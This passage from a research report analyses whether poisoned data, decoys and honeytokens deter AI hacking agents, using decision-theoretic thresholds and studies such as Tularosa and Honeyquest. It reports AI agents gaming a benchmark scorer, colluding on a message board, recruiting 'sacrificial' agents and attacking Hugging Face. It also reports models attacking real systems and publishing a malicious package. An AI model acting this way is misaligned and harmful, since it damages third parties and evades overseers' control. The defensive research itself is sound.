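These laws also weaken counterattack as a deterrent, because a company that publicly announced an illegal trap would be giving evidence against itself. Governments can authorise operations that private companies cannot, so an agent's operator might take a public threat from a state agency more seriously. A private company can still openly threaten to report stolen keys and identifying details to model providers and the police, though this is a smaller punishment.

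## What it means for an agent to pursue a goal over a long horizon

Much of the damage from poisoned data occurs after the attack has ended. Whether an attacker considers that damage beforehand depends on its goal and how far ahead it looks.

### Goal-directedness, horizon and task length

An agent is goal-directed to the degree that its choices serve an aim and change when the way to achieve that aim changes. Suppose an agent is trying to get the contents of a database, and an administrator moves the database to another server. A strongly goal-directed agent looks for the new server, while an agent repeating a habit keeps sending commands to the old one. An agent's horizon is how far in the future a consequence can be and still affect what the agent does now.

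An agent's capability is what it can do when it makes full use of its skills. This is separate from how hard it tries, so a strong model may still make a careless attempt. Horizon also differs from the length of task an agent can finish, although AI researchers often call any task with many steps "long-horizon". An agent can work on an intrusion for 30 hours and give no weight to anything that happens after it submits its result. A decision that takes a second can involve a long horizon, as when someone doesn't open a suspicious attachment because of what might happen next month.

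Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate goal-directedness from capability. They define it as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀).

Here *R* is the agent's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and *R*\* is the expected result if the agent fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the agent did no better than chance. For example, an agent scores 0.5 if it builds block towers averaging 16 cm, when random choices would average 15 cm and full use of its capabilities would average 17 cm.

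Estimating *R*\* is the hard part. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, using a measuring tool whose readings were slightly wrong. It could measure each block any number of times. The researchers separately asked the same model to estimate the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured as carefully as it did for the single block. Other tasks required it to divide blocks into two equal towers, or to build them while random actions and irrelevant text interfered.

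Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most did not make full use of their capabilities, even when tasks involved at most five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each block only once before building its towers. Telling a model to try harder helped only a little. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable property of a model.

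The models skipped measurements, much like the hacking agents that ran an untrusted program once inspecting it became tedious. An agent that skips an easy check on its current task seems unlikely to work out how much a distant loss would matter. But the models are old and the task was simple, and newer models may be more thorough.

A high score would not imply a long horizon either. *R* adds up rewards within the task, so nothing that happens after the last step can affect it. An agent fully directed at today's task should therefore accept a later loss if avoiding it would worsen today's result. Success also doesn't reveal which aim an agent has. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, a system with unwanted aims may still behave well because doing so is useful to it.

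### Three agents on one poisoned server

Imagine a server whose owner has mixed forged records with real ones in a customer database. The server also holds a forged note giving a false address for a supplier's network. Three equally capable agents break in.

One agent's only goal is to finish its present task of copying the database. The forged records do it no harm, because the copy is complete with or without them. Poison matters to this agent only if it prevents the copying, for instance by using up the agent's tokens. The agent's *L*, the further loss from hitting poison, is therefore close to zero.

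Another agent wants to profit from stolen data over the coming year. It loses money when buyers reject the forged records, and it wastes its next attack if its notes contain the false address. It may also lose machines it planned to use again if the owner traces them. These losses come late, but they affect an aim the agent has today.

The last agent has the same year-long aim and also cares what its successors will value. It expects a later model, trained partly on its transcripts, to take over the work. It can therefore lose everything the profit-seeking agent can lose, and it loses more if the poison changes its successor's aims. Changed aims could reduce profits more than poor hacking would, because a successor that no longer wanted the profit might earn nothing.

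The evidence below from real intrusions suggests that current hacking agents are closest to the agent that only copies the database. Their operators can have much longer horizons. A spy agency that plans years ahead can launch agents whose only goal is to copy a database today, and the agency itself then has to be cautious by choosing different targets or giving different instructions. The agent's own horizon matters most when no human chose the target.

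### Discounting a later loss

Economists often describe impatience with a discount factor, δ, which lies between 0 and 1. A loss *L* that arrives *t* steps from now counts as only δ^*t* × *L* today. At a δ of 0.9, a loss 20 steps away counts for about 12% of its size. Adding this to the rule for deciding whether to attack gives

(1 − *q*)*V* − *q*δ^*t* *L* − *c* > 0,

and the chance of poison above which the attacker should stay away becomes

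*q*\* = (*V* − *c*) / (*V* + δ^*t* *L*).

In the earlier example, *V* was 100, *L* was 50, *c* was 5 and the threshold was 0.63. If the loss comes 20 steps later, it counts as about 6 instead of 50, and the threshold rises to 95/106, or about 0.90. The table shows the threshold for an impatient and a patient attacker.

| Steps until the loss | Threshold with δ = 0.9 | Threshold with δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
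| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

When the loss is delayed by 50 steps, the impatient attacker behaves almost as if it did not exist. With a delay of 20 steps, the defender would have to inflict a loss of about 411 to bring the attacker's threshold back to 0.63. An immediate loss of 10 would influence this attacker more than a loss of 50 after 20 steps. A stolen password that stops working within minutes may therefore deter impatient attackers better than a forged file that causes trouble next year.

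A step can be a command, a day or a month, depending on who is deciding. An agent may run twenty commands in a few minutes, while an operator may plan in weeks.

The rule also assumes that the attacker collects *V* immediately. If the prize and the loss both arrive after 20 steps, the threshold for the impatient attacker falls to about 0.39, because the attacker discounts both but bears the cost *c* immediately. Impatience therefore makes attacks with a delayed reward easier to deter. But an agent that cares only about its present task collects its reward when the task ends, even if the operator has to wait longer to profit from the stolen data.

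Steady discounting may not describe a language model well. In training by practice, the model is usually scored at the end of each attempt, and later events cannot change the score. A model trained this way might give full weight to a loss during the run and none to a loss an hour afterwards. In the example, its threshold would jump from 0.63 to 0.95 when the run ended.

### Whether lasting aims would make an agent stay away

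In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known argument that an agent would protect its goals. An agent judges possible futures by its current goals, so it will usually regard a future in which it works towards other ends as a bad result. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters it to enjoy burning them. An agent has reason to protect its goals because they will direct its later actions, even if it does not value them for their own sake.

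Training on corrupted data could change an agent's goals, or those of its successors. An agent with lasting goals therefore has a reason to avoid such data, and a stronger reason if it can't tell in advance what the data will do.

This argument does not directly apply to planted text, which does not change the agent's weights. None of the training-data experiments described earlier came close to giving a model a new long-term aim. An agent trying to protect its successor from poisoned data can still steal data without training on it.

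A long horizon makes the prize more valuable too. Suppose that a break-in gives the attacker lasting access worth 10 per step, starting now. Its total discounted value is

*V* = 10 / (1 − δ),

which is 100 for an attacker with a δ of 0.9 and 1,000 for one with a δ of 0.99. With a loss of 50 after 20 steps and *c* at 5, the impatient attacker's threshold is 0.90 and the patient attacker's is 0.96. The patient attacker cares much more about the poison, but it cares more still about the access. Patience makes an attacker easier to deter only if the harm from the poison grows in its eyes faster than the prize does.

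An agent with lasting aims can also put more resources into protection. A good method for checking files may take more resources than one break-in justifies but be well worth them over a thousand.

The agent can also send a disposable copy of itself to read the suspect files and delete the copy if something goes wrong. If this raises *c* from 5 to 8 and cuts an immediate *L* from 50 to 2, the threshold rises from 0.63 to 0.90. But the copy has to bring back something useful, and it will also bring back any forged record it fails to recognise. Disposable copies therefore protect an agent's weights and machines better than they protect its beliefs.

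These objections leave a fairly narrow case for deterrence. An agent with long-term goals has good reason to stay away if the harm would outlast the benefits of the break-in, the agent can't easily contain that harm, and another target offers nearly as much.

### Whether current agents keep their aims

A later loss can influence an agent only while it still has the aim that the loss would damage. Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from the aim it was given "goal drift". *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to catch because it builds up from actions that each look reasonable. A check at the end may reveal it only after the agent has wasted much work.

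Newer models seem to resist direct pressure fairly well. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that managed a hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, with instructions to maximise profit. Recent models kept to that goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when their context came from a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted the same way and failed to correct it. Hacking tools that share notes between models may have the same weakness, since a weaker model could pass a mistaken aim to a stronger one.

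Long runs can also break down suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, discusses Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the context filling up, so a larger memory might not prevent them.

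Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, ranging from 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time to 1 for a model whose errors are entirely inconsistent.

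The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this, because among attempts at the same programming task, those with more actions had more incoherent errors despite similar average scores. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were no more coherent than smaller models and sometimes less so.

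An incoherent agent would respond unreliably to a threat. Suppose that each copy of an agent has a 90% chance of leaving a poisoned network alone, independently of the others. If an operator launches ten copies, the chance that at least one attacks is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

A threat that usually works on one agent may therefore do little against a large group. But Hägele and colleagues did not test threats, and the models they studied all date from 2025. They also found that combining several attempts or allowing a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence.

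### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 a group of AI agents worked together for days to break into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had driven the intrusion from start to finish. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, most of which failed. In its technical report the following month, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

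OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 found one another on the message board. About 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answers was less important.

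Within hours, the agents had discovered how to calculate any flag without breaking into anything. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify an agent that had obtained its flag this way. They called an agent that had seen its flag too early "poisoned", and Wijk and colleagues found that they sometimes warned newcomers not to look.

This is a real case of AI agents avoiding data because they expected it to harm them later. It also illustrates how deterrence depends on belief, since the agents feared a scorer that read transcripts and OpenAI was not using one. But they feared a lower score on the task they were already pursuing, so they did not need to care about anything beyond that task. The fear also led them to look for cheats that would be harder to detect, rather than to stop cheating, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

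Agents that considered themselves poisoned became useful for dangerous work. Some agents sought out others with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably end their runs. One of these recruiters argued that its target was already poisoned and so had no score to lose. The decision rule predicts such risk-taking when *L* falls to zero. Poison therefore stops working as a threat once an attacker believes it has already suffered the loss. The group also protected its healthy members by putting the risk on what Wijk and colleagues call "sacrificial" agents, much as an attacker could use disposable copies.

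Some agents worked towards results that would come only after their own runs had ended. The agent that had started the message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of other agents. The handover looks like evidence of an aim that outlasts a single run, but it is weak evidence that the first agent cared what its successor valued, because OpenAI had given both the same task. One researcher also told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases.

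Habits may pass to later agents without any agent intending it. OpenAI's agents used a message board in May and June, and the company erased it on 6 July. Two days later, agents built a new one by a different method. OpenAI notes that these agents had trained while the earlier board existed.

The agents showed some caution about immediate damage. Fortune reports that every destructive command they sent to the cloud service was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. But although the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, more than 90% of the 533 that were active on the board at the time joined it. Wijk and colleagues relied on an AI model to read most of the very long transcripts, so their account of the agents' motives is less certain than these counts.

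### Anthropic's assessment of reckless agents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempts to hide. The models could therefore work on a long task without, as far as Anthropic could tell, having aims that would continue after it ended.

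Claude Mythos 5 took the most extreme actions. It spent most of its run trying to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. It succeeded after about 1,400 actions, and 15 outside systems installed the package. Anthropic later replayed the transcript, stopping at various points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers at points soon after it had committed to the plan, but in almost none by the point where it published the package.

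Anthropic then edited the transcript to see what would change the model's behaviour. When it added evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the upload, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as without the evidence. When a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. An agent like this might well ignore a warning that poison *may* be present, because the warning leaves room for doubt.

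When Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the message was the last thing it had read, 55% if one turn of its own activity followed, and 40% if three turns did. The model gave less weight to what it had read earlier. This differs from having a short horizon, which means giving little weight to what comes later, but either could defeat deterrence. A warning at the entrance to a network might have little influence by the time the agent reached the valuable files.

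Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to whether access was permitted. It attacked a real company whose name closely matched that of its fictional target, even though it had identified the company as real. In replays, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a record that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the figure to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read from the site without changing anything. A message from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. The effect of the notice is encouraging for defenders because they can put such text on their own systems. But the notice worked by denying permission, with no mention of a loss, and an operator could weaken its effect by claiming to have permission.

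Giving up also has a downside for an agent that is trying to finish its task. An internal Anthropic research model lost contact with its assigned target and then attacked other companies' systems. When Anthropic replayed the run with an option to quit without penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command to do so did not work.

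The decision rule can include this price. Suppose an agent loses *k* whenever it ends without a result, whether it quits or poison defeats it. The threshold becomes

*q*\* = (*V* − *c* + *k*) / (*V* + *L* + *k*).

With *V* at 100, *L* at 50 and *c* at 5, setting *k* to 100 raises the threshold from 0.63 to 0.78. An operator can therefore make an agent harder to deter by penalising it for coming back with nothing.

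Training can make models less reckless. In simulated versions of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this comparison because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The improvement would help a defender only if the attacker used one of the more careful models.

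## Whether an attacker that suspects a trap holds back

Deterrence requires an attacker to know that poison may be present and to act on that knowledge. Researchers tested this on people before they tested it on AI models. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 139 professional penetration testers each spent a day attacking a copy of a simulated company network. Every copy had 50 real machines, and about half also had 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines did but could not be broken into. The researchers told some participants, "There may be deception on the network," and told the others nothing. This created four groups, which let them separate the effect of the warning from that of the decoys.

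Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed results from 123 participants. One measure was how often each person tried EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing, against a real machine. The researchers had left several machines open to it.

| Group | Participants | Average EternalBlue attempts on real machines | Average minutes until first contact with a decoy |
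|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | – |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | – |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 20.6 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 11.7 |

The warning alone had no statistically significant effect on any measure. A few people blamed decoys that did not exist, including one who reported spending most of the day on false trails. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that their simulated network was too tidy for a bluff to work, since a real network has many oddities that a suspicious intruder could mistake for traps.

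Combining decoys with a warning hindered attackers most, but warned participants reached their first decoy sooner than unwarned ones and aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys (3.4 on average, against 1.7). Many seem to have gone looking for the deception. One who wrote "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception" was the only participant who correctly identified any decoys, but also mistook several real machines for fakes. In an earlier pilot, people told specifically to expect decoys did start more slowly, so the wording of a warning may matter.

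Eleven of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those without a warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute the difference to slower progress rather than caution, because the warned group kept setting off other alerts all day.

None of this shows that a warning would keep an attacker away, because the participants had been hired to attack this network for the day, had no other target, and suffered no consequences if a decoy exposed them. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that those who believed in the deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated. A criminal who became frustrated might move on to another company.

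### Bait in a questionnaire

Kahlhofer and colleagues built *Honeyquest* (2024), an online questionnaire, to measure quickly how tempting different kinds of bait are. Participants read short extracts from computer systems, such as file listings and server logs, and mark individual lines. Some extracts contain a real weakness, some contain bait, and some contain neither. The 47 participants took the bait 37% of the time.

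*Honeyquest for LLMs*, a 2026 study by Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security firm Horizon3, gave a version of this test to AI models. Each model had to mark the lines that looked worth attacking and the lines that looked like traps. The study covered 21 models, 174 extracts and 10,962 decisions, or three per model for each extract. Horizon3 summarised the results that July in a white paper, *Hacking the Hackers*.

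The models took the bait 78.5% of the time, more than twice as often as people. Rates ranged from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Obvious bait, such as exposed passwords and keys, worked best, drawing the models in 83 to 100% of the time.

The models chose more of the bait than people did, but they also correctly identified more of the real weaknesses (77.6%, compared with 44% for people). Neither group was good at telling the two apart. People chose real weaknesses only slightly more often than bait (44% against 37%), and models chose both about equally often. The main difference may be that models attacked about twice as much of everything, which would fit an attacker that sees no reason to be selective.

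### Naming a trap and attacking it anyway

Many models attacked a trap after writing that they suspected one. When a model's reasoning mentioned a trap, the model attacked the trap 73.4% of the time and correctly avoided it only 20% of the time. Prinos, Brush and Denton call this the recognition–action gap.

Recognising traps seemed to do little to help models resist them. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and took 73% of the bait, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in only 10% and took 68%. Across the 21 models, the rank correlation between recognising traps and resisting them was close to zero (*r* = +0.08, *p* = 0.73). A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the models that score high on one thing also score high on the other. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.49 by the usual approximation, so recognition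 might still have a moderate effect.

The examples in the white paper suggest several reasons for the gap. Opus 4.7 noticed an extremely old version of a web server and called it "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing". It judged that the chance of success justified the risk, which may be reasonable. Kimi K2.5 correctly flagged two lines as traps and avoided them, but attacked a third line without recognising that it was also a trap. Opus 4.8 attacked one piece of bait after writing, "Nothing here is shaped like deliberate bait," so it had not recognised that trap.

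An agent can also spot one decoy and trust another during a real attack. Roh and colleagues found that in five runs of the Gingerbread House experiment, ARTEX labelled one item a decoy but reported another planted secret as genuine.

A mention of a trap is also weaker evidence of suspicion when the question asks about traps. If Opus discusses traps in nearly every answer, it may be responding to the instructions as much as to anything in the extract. A better measure would be the probability the model assigns to each line being a trap. Researchers could then check whether the model avoids a line more often as that probability rises.

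### What touching a trap cost the models

The models faced no penalty for marking a trap as a target. hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in a single turn, with no tools and no memory. Nobody could lock it out, trace it or end its attack. Neither hrbrmstr nor the white paper mentions an instruction to avoid detection, and without one, a model would have had no reason to treat an alarm as a bad result.

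The decision rule shows how much this matters. Suppose that a password is worth 10 if it is genuine and costs 0.1 to try. If a fake does no further harm, the attacker should try the password unless it thinks the chance of a trap is above

(10 − 0.1) / (10 + 0) = 0.99.

Now suppose that a fake raises an alarm that ends an intrusion worth another 90. The threshold becomes

(10 − 0.1) / (10 + 90) ≈ 0.10.

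An attacker who puts the chance of a trap at 50% should try the password in the first case and leave it alone in the second. The questionnaire resembles the first case, so a model that recognised the bait and took it may have made a sensible choice. The study is good evidence that bait attracts models when they have nothing to lose by taking it, but poor evidence about deterrence, because the models faced no threat of loss.

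A proper test would give all the models the same extracts, but tell some that a single alert ends the attack and others that alerts have no effect. If both groups took the same amount of bait, the models' tendency to recognise a trap and take the bait anyway would be a real obstacle to deterrence.

Tests on live systems come slightly closer to answering this question. The agents in Tracebit's July experiment had instructions to stay hidden, but alerts had no consequences for them either.

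*Optional Traps* describes an experiment in which a group of small AI agents attacked a practice service that contained a planted key. The service cut off any agent that used the key. Three agents used it within a minute of the service offering it, and the service then refused all 58 of their later requests, including attempts to use the same key again several minutes later. A punishment changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent connects it with what it did. These agents ran on a model of only 9.7 billion parameters, and a stronger model might have worked out why it had lost access.

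### Warnings to agents on live networks

In June 2026, Tracebit published another experiment, which tested ten leading models in an imitation company account on Amazon's cloud. Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026) reports that telling agents they might face deception cut the rate at which they fully compromised the account from 20% to 3%. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models whose success fell sharply. hrbrmstr describes the experiment as a replication of the Tularosa study.

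The result seems to conflict with *Honeyquest for LLMs*, in which suspicion made little difference. Prinos, Brush and Denton acknowledge the conflict and call for research into whether it comes from the setting, the instructions or the kind of deception. One possible explanation is that small hesitations add up during a long attack. Suppose that a full compromise takes five steps, and that a warning makes the agent abandon each step 32% of the time when it would otherwise have continued. The success rate falls to

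0.20 × 0.68^5 ≈ 0.03.

An agent in this example still takes most of the bait it sees, as the models did in the questionnaire, but it rarely completes the whole attack.

The warning reduced the damage, but the agents still attacked the network. They may have avoided valuable resources out of caution, which would be partial deterrence, or achieved less because they spent so much effort on checking, which would be degradation. Researchers cannot tell which happened from a success rate. They would have to count how often an agent found a usable weakness, gave the risk of a trap as its reason for leaving it, and did not come back.

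Tracebit doubts that defenders can use this effect, because they don't write the attacker's instructions to its agent. But defenders do control the text that the agent reads on their network, and the company's October study suggests that this can be enough. The study used a fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries. According to *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), the fake report alone cut the number of runs that reached any objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 for GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek combined.

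This is the closest any of these experiments comes to deterrence. The report probably worked so well because it was specific. If the only consequence of hitting a trap is a failed attempt, an attacker should avoid a target only when it is almost certain that the target is fake. A general warning makes the attacker slightly doubt every resource on the network, but a document that names particular resources can make it almost certain that the ones the defender wants to protect are fake.

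However, the report worked by deceiving the agents, and it did not hold back OpenAI's Astra. With all nine of Tracebit's traps in place, Astra reached at least one objective in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Claude Opus, 2 of 10 for GLM and none of 40 for the other four models. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive.

### Whether bait draws agents away from real targets

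People in the original Honeyquest study attacked real weaknesses 22% less often when bait was present. Models attacked them 9.9% more often, a change too small to distinguish from chance. *Hacking the Hackers* concludes that an AI attacker attacks both the bait and the real target, so defenders should not rely on decoys to lead it away.

The questionnaire made this easy, because a model could mark several lines in one answer. On a live network, an attacker has limited time and must choose what to try next. Tularosa participants aimed commands at an average of 23 real machines when decoys were present, compared with 32 without decoys. Perry's AI attackers aimed most of their commands at decoys.

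Whether a suspicious agent holds back still depends on what the decoy offers. AgentSnare found that agents skipped fixed traps when they already had a promising way in. Tracebit's fake report made the real targets look dangerous, but a fake password placed beside a real one doesn't make the real one less attractive, and an agent that can try both in a few seconds has no reason to choose between them.

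When OpenAI discussed the Hugging Face intrusion at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, it recommended honeytokens because an agent could not be sure whether a credential would work or trigger an investigation. Tracebit quotes OpenAI's speaker as saying, "Uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker." The warning experiment supports this, but slowing an attacker is not the same as deterring it. The argument also assumes that an agent would try to avoid an investigation, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed little sign of doing so.

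### The case for using decoys as alarms

Decoys work very well as alarms if agents keep touching things they suspect. In November 2026, Tracebit tested this by running AntiFox, a modified copy of ARTEX, with six models in a cloud account that contained canaries and the nine traps from its October study. The agents touched a canary in all 59 runs.

| Model running in ARTEX | Median time to first canary | Runs that reached an objective |
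|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 |

If ARTEX touched a canary in fewer than 95% of such attacks, it would do so in 59 attacks in a row less than one time in 20. This estimate applies only to accounts and canaries like Tracebit's. The agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without canaries or traps, and in 11 of 59 runs with both. Tracebit added the canaries and traps together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

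A canary's alert is also easier to interpret than most signs of an attack, because it identifies the account that touched the canary. Tracebit cites an intrusion, reported by Google, in which an ARTEX agent produced 240 log entries while trying to take control of a server. Someone had to pick those entries out from everything else that happened in the same hour.

Thinkst, which sells decoys, argues that an intruder looking for access to a company's cloud can't resist a key that appears to provide it. Tracebit, another seller, adds that an AI agent tries everything within reach because computing is cheap and it gains nothing by hesitating. By that account, agents lose so little from a failed attempt that the risk of a decoy doesn't deter them, which is also why decoys catch them.

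Tracebit has a large commercial interest in this conclusion. When it announced its June study, the company described AI attackers as an existential threat to a business like its own, which had designed its canaries to deceive humans. But independent work on a smaller scale supports the case for detection. In *Optional Traps*, a model with 4 billion parameters attacked a practice service 20 times in each of three conditions. With a real key exposed, the model stole the protected records every time. It stole nothing when the leak was closed or when a fake key replaced the real one. But it used the fake key in 19 of the 20 sessions, and the service identified the attacker and cut it off.

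All the measurable reduction in theft therefore came from repairing the weakness, while the decoy revealed who was attacking. Most studies of deception lack this comparison because they test decoys on a network that still has its weaknesses. In a separate test on Google's cloud, the service blocked an attacker about 0.3 seconds after the attacker began logging in to a decoy, while a legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests.

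But AI agents make false alarms more likely. In another test, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one it found on the service instead, and the service locked it out. An automatic response should therefore be easy to reverse. The service in these tests blocked clients for only 15 minutes. To reduce false alarms, Tracebit lets companies register their approved AI agents and steer them away from canaries.

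### Whether operators would make their agents more careful

The agents may not always ignore traps. Tracebit's June experiment shows that a one-sentence warning in the instructions can make a model much more cautious, and any operator could add one. But the warned agents achieved full compromise much less often, which gives operators a reason to leave the warning out.

A rough calculation shows when caution would pay. According to Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, the June study comprised 951 runs, and canaries alerted the defender first in 95.9% of those in which the account was compromised. Let *p* be the chance that the defender stops an attack after receiving an alert. An unwarned agent then succeeds about

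0.20 × (1 − 0.959*p*)

of the time. Suppose, generously, that a warned agent never sets off an alert and succeeds 3% of the time. The operator does better with the warned agent only if *p* is above about 0.89. At present, few companies are likely to stop nine attacks out of ten within minutes of an alert. The median warning in the study was eight minutes, and a person may take longer than that to notice the message. An operator who wants as many break-ins as possible should therefore prefer the reckless agent.

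Automatic responses could change this. If companies cut off intruders within a second of an alert, as the service in *Optional Traps* did, *p* could approach 1 and carelessness would do attackers much more harm. Operators would then have a reason to warn their agents about traps, and operators who need to keep a campaign secret might already have one.

Researchers have begun to test agents briefed about decoys, as in *Rouxii* (2026), but training could have a more lasting effect than instructions. Developers could reduce the reward a model gets for finishing a task each time it triggers an alert. The model would then learn to avoid the resources most likely to be fake, if it could identify them. Tracebit expects its published research to enter models' training data soon. It also argues that a model will struggle to become an excellent attacker without remaining vulnerable to deception, because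 it has to explore unfamiliar systems and follow promising leads to find a way in.

Penalising an agent for setting off alerts would not necessarily make it less willing to attack. Greater caution protects the network only if the agent can't recognise decoys, because it will then have to pass over real passwords and files that look suspicious, as the warned red-teamer did with real machines. An agent that can recognise decoys will avoid them and continue to the real targets, and the defender will also lose the alarm the decoys would have raised.

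## Whether a capable agent can tell poison from truth

Poison can deter an attacker that has to act without knowing what is fake. An attacker that can find out first need not stay away, because it can leave the fakes alone and attack whatever is real. In the example used earlier, a successful attack is worth *V* = 100, poison costs the attacker *L* = 50 and an attempt costs *c* = 5. If the attacker puts the chance of poison at *q* = 0.8 and has no way to check, it expects

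0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 − 5 = −25,

so it stays out.

Now give the attacker a perfect check that costs *t*, which it can make before paying *c*. Four times in five the check reveals poison, and the attacker leaves having lost only *t*. One time in five it attacks and gains 95. Its expected gain is

0.2 × 95 − *t* = 19 − *t*,

so it attacks again whenever *t* is below 19. More generally, an attacker that relies on such a check stays away only if

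*q* > 1 − *t* / (*V* − *c*).

The condition no longer includes *L*. Making the poison ten times as harmful would not deter this attacker, because it never uses the poison. To deter it, the defender has to make fakes more common or checking harder.

The difficulty and risk of checking data depend on what the attacker wants to know. An agent can test a password in a second by logging in, but the attempt may set off an alarm. If it quietly copies a customer database, it may find nothing on the network that shows whether the records are true. Most of the false entries that AURA planted in knowledge graphs, for instance, survived automatic cleaning.

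### Gans's model of bait and checking

In *Calibrated Bait*, the economist Gans (2026) asks how a defender should use honeytokens when intruders can check them. In his model, the defender owns a collection of keys and knows which are fake, while the intruder knows only how common fakes are among keys of the kind it has found. An intruder who uses a real key gains access and harms the defender, but using a fake one exposes the intruder, which benefits the defender.

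A defender who values detection highly wants this intruder to keep using the keys rather than be deterred. The best share of fakes among the keys is therefore the highest at which the intruder will still use one. Gans shows that this is also the share at which the intruder has most to gain from checking.

In the earlier example, the intruder gains a net 95 from trying a real key and loses 55 from trying a fake one.

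| Share of fakes | Expected gain without a check | Expected gain with a free, perfect check | Most the intruder would pay for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65 | 76 | 11 |
| 40% | 35 | 57 | 22 |
| 63% | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 80% | 0 (stays out) | 19 | 19 |
| 95% | 0 (stays out) | 5 | 5 |

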